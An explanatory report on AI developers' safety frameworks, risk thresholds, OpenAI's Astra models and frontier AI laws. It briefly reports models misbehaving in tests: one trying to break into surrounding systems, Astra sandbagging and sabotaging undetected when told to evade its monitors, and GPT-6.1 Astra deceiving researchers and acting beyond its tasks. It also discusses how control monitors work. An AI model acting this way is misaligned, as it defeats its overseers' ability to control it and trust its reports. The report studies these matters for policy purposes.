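*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered Google DeepMind's score for defining its risk tolerance after the third version of the company's framework allowed it to justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little risk relative to competitors' models. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers also count the models they expect competitors to release, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

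There is nevertheless good reason to consider what competitors have released. A safeguard prevents harm only if the attacker cannot easily get the same help elsewhere, but it inconveniences legitimate users either way. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model adds little risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible. It would reserve the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and allow the release of those well below the frontier after lighter checks. This would save scarce evaluators a lot of work.

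Anthropic, by contrast, argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while its competitors went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company has therefore given up its earlier commitment to reduce its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors do. It acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

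The first argument is stronger the more attackers would switch to another model. Suppose 100 attackers try to use a model and its safeguards stop 90 of them. If all 90 switch to an equally capable model without safeguards, the safeguards have achieved nothing. If only 60 switch, removing the safeguards would help 30 more attackers. Williams and colleagues give several reasons why some would not switch. Attackers may not know that the other model can help, or may find it too hard to run, especially if it is an open-weight model that needs its own hardware. Some may also gain from using both models together. Skilled attackers can probably overcome these obstacles, so the argument for a competitor baseline is weakest for novices, who are the focus of most biological thresholds.

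The marginal risk argument mostly fails for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, even if a competitor's chatbot is equally bad. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS*, which dismisses the whole concept as an excuse, describes a hypothetical laboratory with poor security and a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. That is an 11% chance each year, and it does not shrink because another laboratory is just as careless. The comparison is strong for accidents but does not answer the point about attackers who can use another model instead.

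A company also has to know what its competitors' models can do and how well their safeguards work, but it has little reliable information about either. A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous ability in its own model adds safeguards as a precaution. But if it also assumes that a competitor's model is dangerous because it cannot rule that out, it gains a reason to weaken its own safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework guarded against this by requiring the company to confirm the competitor's release rigorously, announce any change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

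European transport regulation has a similar rule, known by its French initials as GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. However, GAMAB does not let risk rise at all, and a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model adds to those already in use. Comparison with competitors can also raise standards in AI. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic has promised to match competitors' protections when these are more effective and cost about the same.

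Developers could report risk against both kinds of baseline, since a pre-AI baseline shows how far AI has raised the danger and a post-AI baseline shows how much of it one company could prevent by holding back. Neither determines which companies should hold back once the total is too high. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes "risk budgets" that cap the contribution of each component of an AI system to the expected harm. One could divide a national limit among developers similarly, so that each of ten companies might add one success per 10,000 years instead of one per 1,000. Someone would need the authority to divide the limit and to decide how much of it a new developer gets.

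### Who may set the level

At present, developers mostly set the acceptable level of risk themselves. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars in losses, from a single incident, but it gives no figure for the acceptable probability of such an incident. OpenAI takes advice from its own Safety Advisory Group and, where available, outside experts, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and documents its reasons. In American aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and companies have to meet it.

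The best argument for letting developers choose the threshold is that they understand their models better than any outsider and can revise a limit in weeks when a new ability appears. This knowledge helps them estimate how large the risk is, but it gives them no special insight into whether people should have to bear it, or how many deaths would be acceptable in exchange for faster medical research. Participants in the AISI and OECD workshop described the choice of a threshold as full of value judgements, which a precise-looking probability can conceal.

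Knowledge inside an organisation may also fail to reach the people who decide. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) recounts that the physicist Richard Feynman found the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Two shuttles were eventually lost in 135 flights, which is close to the engineers' figure. An AI company whose income depends on a release has at least as much reason as NASA's managers had to prefer the lower estimate. Outside reviewers therefore need to be able to question the company's engineers as well as read the final report.

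The usual tools of corporate risk management do not remove this conflict of interest. One standard technique, risk-bearing capacity, limits risk to what an organisation can bear without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. For an AI developer, this would measure the danger to the company, although most victims of a cyberattack or epidemic would be outside it.

A regulator can hold all developers to the same limit, which would largely answer Anthropic's worry about losing ground to less careful competitors. Anthropic writes that having third parties govern all the relevant developers is "likely" the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry. A regulator can also add up the risks from many companies and obtain intelligence about attackers that no developer has. But it depends on those companies for much of what it knows about the models. Governments have conflicts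 of interest too, since they may want their own country's developers to stay ahead or want to use the models for defence. Still, the experts in the OECD survey objected strongly to letting companies set thresholds alone.

Parliaments have the clearest authority to decide how much risk the public must accept. They work slowly and few of their members could judge a claim about uplift, but they could set a limit without judging such claims. In the worked example, a parliament could set the limit of one extra attack per 1,000 years, a regulator could estimate the number of attempts, and developers could submit evidence about the rise in the chance of success. If the regulator raised its estimate from 10 attempts a year to 1,000 because of new intelligence, the permitted uplift would fall a hundredfold without another vote. Each body would be responsible for the part it can judge, though a regulator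 under pressure could permit more uplift by choosing a low estimate of attempts.

The people exposed to the risk should also have a say in what level is acceptable. Airline passengers choose to fly and benefit from the journey, but someone who catches an engineered disease may never have used the model that helped make it. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to involve the public, for example through panels that bring together different groups. Panel members might struggle to judge the difference between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in a million, but they could say which harms they would never risk for convenience and what benefits they would expect in return for risking the others.

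National procedures for setting risk limits leave out most of the people exposed. An epidemic that began with help from an American model would spread to countries whose citizens had no say in the American limit, and a strict limit of their own would do little to protect them. Anthropic recommends that governments harmonise their rules, including standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. That would make the limits consistent, but the few countries that host the leading developers would probably have the most influence over where they were set.

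## What developers do when a model reaches a threshold

Until a regulator sets the limits, a developer's own safety framework is the main guide to what happens after an alarming test result. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, as they had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before. They wrote much of these frameworks for models that did not yet exist. Some of those models have since been built, and the companies have had to decide how to interpret what they wrote.

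### From the first test to the release decision

The core of a framework is a set of if-then commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by SaferAI, treats each commitment as a pair of measurements, one of the danger and one of the safeguards:

if danger score ≥ *a*, then safeguard score ≥ *b*, or the developer stops

In the example of the novice who attacks a company, *a* might be success in half of simulated break-ins, and *b* might be filters that block 99% of requests for help with break-ins. If the filters block only 90%, the developer holds the model back until they improve. The numbers are invented because none of the twelve frameworks specifies how often safeguards against misuse must work.

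At OpenAI, staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews both, assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders make the decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can reverse their decision.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer use a Risk Report to decide how to respond when a model reaches a threshold. The report must state the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the argument depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with every model, but it promises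 a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

Developers need a safety case to support their judgement about residual risk, even if they don't call it that. SaferAI's study lists the usual arguments: that the model cannot do the dangerous thing (inability), that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could (control), and that the model is unlikely to try (alignment). As models improve, developers can no longer argue inability and have to rely on the other two arguments, which are harder to test.

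### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compared

The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described developers' frameworks as they stood in late 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. It published version 3.0 on 24 February and had revised it four times by 8 July. OpenAI was still applying its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, when it assessed its Astra model in September 2026. The entries for Google DeepMind describe the version of its framework that SaferAI graded.

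| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
| Levels | "High" and "Critical" | One threshold per risk | Mostly one "Critical Capability Level" per risk |
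| Required action | Safeguards at "High", and a halt to further development at "Critical" until they meet a higher standard | Keep at least the current protections against weapons misuse, and publish risk analyses | Recommended security levels, and safeguards that the company "may" use |

The most surprising gap is that Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though its Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Earlier versions of the policy listed cyber operations as an ability under "active assessment", but GovAI notes that version 3.0 dropped this without explanation. Anthropic puts cyber safeguards on its models, but the policy doesn't tie them to a level of ability.

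Whether a model crosses a threshold for automated research can depend on a few words in the definition. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress. Since July 2026, Anthropic has specified that the rate must be double both what it would expect without AI and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose progress once multiplied a model's effective computing power by 9 a year, would now multiply it by only 3 without AI, and multiplies it by 9 with AI's help. AI has doubled the rate, since two years at a factor of 3 also give 9, but the threshold would require doubling the earlier rate too, which means a factor of 81 a year. METR's estimate that AI might be doubling Anthropic's pace therefore does not settle whether the company has crossed its threshold.

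Anthropic uses the double test to detect progress that keeps accelerating, rather than progress at a steady pace. This reasoning is coherent, but a company could hand most of its research to AI without triggering the threshold, as long as other obstacles grew at the same time. A second trigger in the policy applies when models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

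### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic used to sort its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the ordinary set, and ASL-3 was a stricter set meant mainly to stop people with modest skills and resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. In October 2024 the company changed the burden of proof so that it had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold, instead of waiting for the model to fail a test fixed in advance.

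This rule is why Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having shown that the model had crossed the line. In plans published in 2024, Anthropic had described four layers of protection against misuse:

- access controls, which let vetted customers work with looser restrictions
- classifiers, smaller models that check requests and answers as they appear
- slower and more thorough monitoring of past conversations
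- a rapid response to new jailbreaks, including retraining the classifiers

A separate security standard covered theft of the model, with measures such as requiring several people to authorise access to the weights.

On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed that security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal the model. It argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by jailbreaking than by theft. The argument is fair for novices. But changing a requirement in the month it takes effect looks bad, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company corrected the standard or fitted it to what it could deliver. Anthropic did at least publish the change and its reasons.

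Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced the safeguards at reasonable cost and had been improving them since. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade competitors and governments to act, but this mostly did not happen. Uncertainty about the risk was enough to justify Anthropic's own precautions but not to persuade most others. The company could not show that the risk was either low or high, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity", and a long laboratory trial that it had supported did not settle the matter.

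Anthropic handled a similar doubt about AI research differently. Its old policy required a written case on the risks of misalignment once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which gave readers a safety case to examine even though the company had not declared the threshold crossed.

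### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the policy's best-known commitment. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text said the safety levels implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts most of the demanding measures in the second group. For example, it recommends protection from theft by well-resourced attackers for models that could help create novel biological weapons, but it commits Anthropic only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

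Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was that a company which pauses alone leaves the lead to less careful developers. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also gave three other reasons: the ambiguity of the thresholds had weakened its public case, governments had moved slowly, and the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach. On the last point it cited RAND, which considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

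Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger very expensive measures or even a pause. A company may describe a model's dangers more honestly if admitting them has no such consequences.

Critics replied that a promise was never worth much if the company drops it when it becomes hard to keep. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any laboratory's safety promises. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot.

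The charge that Anthropic broke a promise is partly right. The commitment was conditional from the start, because the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, the clause applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But as GovAI points out, many people understood the commitment as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

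Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it on balance. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third, though they worry that it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely and gives other companies an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes only collective action will work.

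Their list leaves out a promise to pause for a limited time, such as up to eight weeks, while a company builds missing safeguards. A company would rarely lose its lead by doing this. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, and it has retained two conditional promises. It will delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, or strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make strong arguments for their models' safety. Both kinds of evidence will be hard to get, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met.

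In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. Within six weeks, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report. Launching a project is easy, and the company replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

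### OpenAI's Astra reaches "Critical"

Six months later, OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, did slow down. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had come to this conclusion the night before.

A model meets this threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity only in February, so it had about half a year to prepare for the next level.

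| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | Paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused internal work with it that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Announced a pause in some model work |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
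| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began the release |

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman as saying the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios took this as a sign that OpenAI's model Astra was misaligned. But OpenAI later described Astra as its most aligned model yet, and the first pause followed an attack in which Astra had played no part. Days before Altman's statement, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

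OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence for the Critical rating. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack on a hardened browser that took effect when someone opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. These are few targets, and the threshold specifies "many", so the rating took some judgement. In December, AISI's results on its hardest simulated network supported the rating.

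OpenAI's case for releasing such a model had to cover misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. To reduce misuse, it had trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On a set of requests designed to trick models into giving cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would still get past Astra's refusals at least once about 59% of the time. The company therefore added classifiers, tighter limits on high-risk accounts and continuous red-teaming, but it did not give a success rate for all the safeguards combined.

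For unauthorised actions, OpenAI combined an alignment argument with a control argument. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, run with safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The control argument depends on automated monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop suspicious activity. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI was therefore relying more on Astra's good behaviour, which evaluation awareness makes hard to test.

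Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use the model's strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI warned that extra checks would sometimes interrupt harmless work, including work unrelated to security.

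### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises OpenAI's commitment at the Critical level as halting further development until safeguards meet a Critical standard. If "development" means all work on the model, OpenAI did not halt it, because smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls throughout August. On 28 August, four days before announcing the Critical rating, the company also restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra.

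OpenAI could answer that it kept its commitment, which only forbids development without adequate safeguards. It paused the work that did not meet its new security rules and resumed the large run once the new requirements for that run were in place. But on this reading, the commitment is only a promise to add safeguards, which is much less than most people would take a halt to mean.

The halt did not formally apply while OpenAI only suspected that Astra was Critical. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had also judged the safeguards sufficient, so the halt never had to begin. Anthropic's 2024 rule would have closed this gap, because it treated a model as over the threshold unless the developer could show that it was below.

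Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the safeguards met the Critical standard, because the company had not described that standard in any detail beforehand. OpenAI wrote much of it during the same weeks it had to meet it. Months earlier, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had found that OpenAI specified its security measures for High models but not for Critical ones, and gave the company a score of 10% for defining how secure a model must be.

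The slowdown was still substantial. OpenAI delayed its most important product, held back training runs and paid for large-scale monitoring, though no law required it to. It also released Astra less than four weeks after the first announcement. This weakens Anthropic's argument that a developer who pauses alone will fall behind, at least for pauses of a few weeks.

### The model OpenAI did not release

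On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it fell short of OpenAI's standards (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*).

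*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that GPT-6.1 Astra did not follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, where such behaviour does the most damage.

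GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its propensities, while the thresholds in OpenAI's framework are mainly about capabilities. OpenAI had just released a model with a Critical ability because it judged the model well behaved. A less obedient successor with similar abilities would have undermined that reason for release.

This is the clearest known case of a leading developer cancelling a finished model's release because of alignment tests. Cancelling was easier because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and OpenAI could try again with another version, which it released in November as GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders cannot check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, because OpenAI has not published the standard in a form that allows this. OpenAI had also raised its alignment requirements after the Hugging Face incident, so GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed a test that it would have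 passed in the spring.

### Grading the frameworks

SaferAI's researchers graded all twelve frameworks in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. For each criterion, one researcher scored the framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and two others checked the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

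| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, so it says nothing about the rewrite.

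The developers scored especially low on stating how much risk they would accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Several frameworks describe the harm they are meant to prevent. xAI's refers to more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the twelve states what probability of such harm the company would tolerate, or explains how the company would choose one. Google DeepMind explicitly sets no acceptance criteria for its misalignment levels, which it calls exploratory.

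The frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest for their policies on halting development, at 50% each. Anthropic's score reflected the commitment it withdrew two months later.

The study graded documents, not conduct, so a company with excellent internal practices and a short public framework would score badly, as the researchers acknowledge. A company could also score too well if it doesn't follow its framework. According to the study, xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. Anthropic, reviewing its first year under its own policy, found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests.

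A second objection is that SaferAI took the criteria from a framework it had proposed itself, and had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Rankings also change with the method. Meta finished slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking, but AI Lab Watch, another grader, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also counted what the companies do outside their frameworks. The order of the companies therefore means little. The low scores are harder to dismiss, since a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

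The developers' best answer is that the science of evaluation is too young for precise promises. This is a good defence of their low scores for risk tolerance, but it does not explain two other gaps. Seven of the twelve frameworks in the study had no role for internal auditors, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A company can commit to both without any advance in the science.

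## Thresholds written into law

Until 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. In California, doing so became punishable on 1 January 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of the most capable models and order them to withdraw a model. The California and EU laws both still let developers choose how capable a model must be before they have to act, so it matters a lot who can overrule that choice.

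### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act reserves its strictest rules on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk", meaning that their most advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. A developer whose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it, which partly makes up for the weakness of using compute as the threshold.

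Developers of these models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), these duties came into force on 2 August 2025, and a Code of Practice is the standard way to show compliance. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, with Bengio among the chairs. In their statement, the chairs call it a voluntary tool. A developer that does not sign it, such as Meta, must show compliance with the Act by other means.

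Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a cycle of risk assessment for each model. For a new model with strong hacking skills, it would go roughly like this:

1. The developer identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and it must look for others.
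2. It writes scenarios for each risk, such as a novice using the model to break into a hospital's network.
3. It tests the model, with enough elicitation to match what a realistic attacker could achieve and with precautions against sandbagging. Independent outside evaluators must usually test it too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.
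4. It compares the results, with a safety margin, against tiers of capability that it has defined in advance.
5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risk again, or holds the model back.
6. It sends its results and reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The Code is fairly demanding about testing but much less so about how much risk is acceptable. It gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. Under Commitment 4, however, developers specify their own criteria for acceptable risk and decide for themselves whether a model meets them.

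CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that developers must fix measurable tiers beforehand, because they then cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. The requirement improves on phrases such as "sufficiently minimize", but CSET overstates how firm the tiers are. A developer may revise its framework if it explains the change to the AI Office. According to the law firm BCLP, a developer must also review its risk assessment at least every 12 months.

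The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations or appoint experts to do so, and request access to a model's code. If the Commission finds a serious systemic risk, it can require safeguards, restrict the model's sale, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, after what the compliance site GPAI Safeguards calls a grace period. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

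However, the Act does not require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" on 1 September and began releasing it on 3 September. If the AI Office had received the report on the day of the rating, it would have had two days to read it. The Commission can still act after a release. This works for a model on the company's own servers, but not for one whose weights have been published. The Commission would also have to show that the developer's safeguards were inadequate, even though the law sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

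### California's SB 53

SB 53 does put a number on harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
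- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

California's law therefore sets the severity *S* in the earlier formula for a risk threshold, P(harm of at least severity *S*) < *p*, but not the probability *p*. A developer may interpret "foreseeable and material" as a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

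The cyberattack clause is also narrower than it looks, because damage may not count, however large, if a novice supervises the model by directing it step by step through a break-in. The damage probably does count if the novice gives an agent the same goal and leaves it to work unsupervised. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, late amendments also exempted risks from information that a public source already provides in much the same form. This exemption is a kind of marginal risk test, with everything already public as the baseline.

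Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers must publish a framework, post a report before offering a new frontier model to others, send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to it. The full set applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the framework, a company has to describe how it:

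- sets and applies thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- reviews its safeguards before release or extensive internal use
- uses outside assessors
- secures the model's weights
- responds to incidents

The company must then follow its framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about 13 minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. A company would break the law if its framework promised that filters would block 99% of requests for attack code and it released a model whose filters blocked 90%. The same release would be legal if the company first changed the figure to 90%, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

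Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law does not require companies to have reasonable safeguards. A company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. Under SB 53, no official can stop a release or order a company to tighten a threshold. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds that the final version of SB 53 dropped the Attorney General's power to make rules. The Department of Technology instead recommends changes to the legislature, which has to pass a new law to adopt them.

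Defenders of SB 53 see its modesty as a strength. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Besides requiring companies to publish documents, the law penalizes materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. A company has less reason to overstate its safety practices in its framework when it knows its engineers can speak to the state.

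The Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, published a guide to the law's implementation in November 2026, about a year after the law passed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as an answer to the evidence dilemma, because it makes companies produce evidence that legislators can use later. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasons for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto.

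Singer and colleagues identify several choices that California still has to get right, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want the state to strengthen outside evaluation, ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

These recommendations suggest that the law is stronger on "trust" than on "verify". A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to hire any. The late amendments also limited some categories of incident to events that cause actual harm, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not qualify on that ground, though it might under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers.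 Officials could therefore fail to hear about the near misses that would most help them decide where to set a threshold.

The guide's writers know the law well, but some have since joined organizations with a stake in it. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another works at Anthropic, which has to submit them.

### New York, South Korea and China

Britain, whose institute runs many of the best-known tests, has no comparable statute. Three other governments have answered the same questions in different ways:

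| | Who sets the threshold | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer | Nobody |
| South Korea's framework act | The government sets a compute line, and the developer judges the risk | The developer | The science ministry, by ordering a company to stop or correct a violation |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Officials and experts describe risk levels without numerical limits | The developer | Nobody under the framework, but regulators can under other rules |

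New York's RAISE Act was much stronger when the legislature passed it in 2025. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, that version required companies to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban on release and brought it close to California's law. It still gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect in January 2027.

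South Korea's act, in force since January 2026, applies its safety duties to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a figure the government set by decree. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and send the results to the science ministry. The threshold has the same weakness as California's, but the government can change a decree without going back to parliament. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

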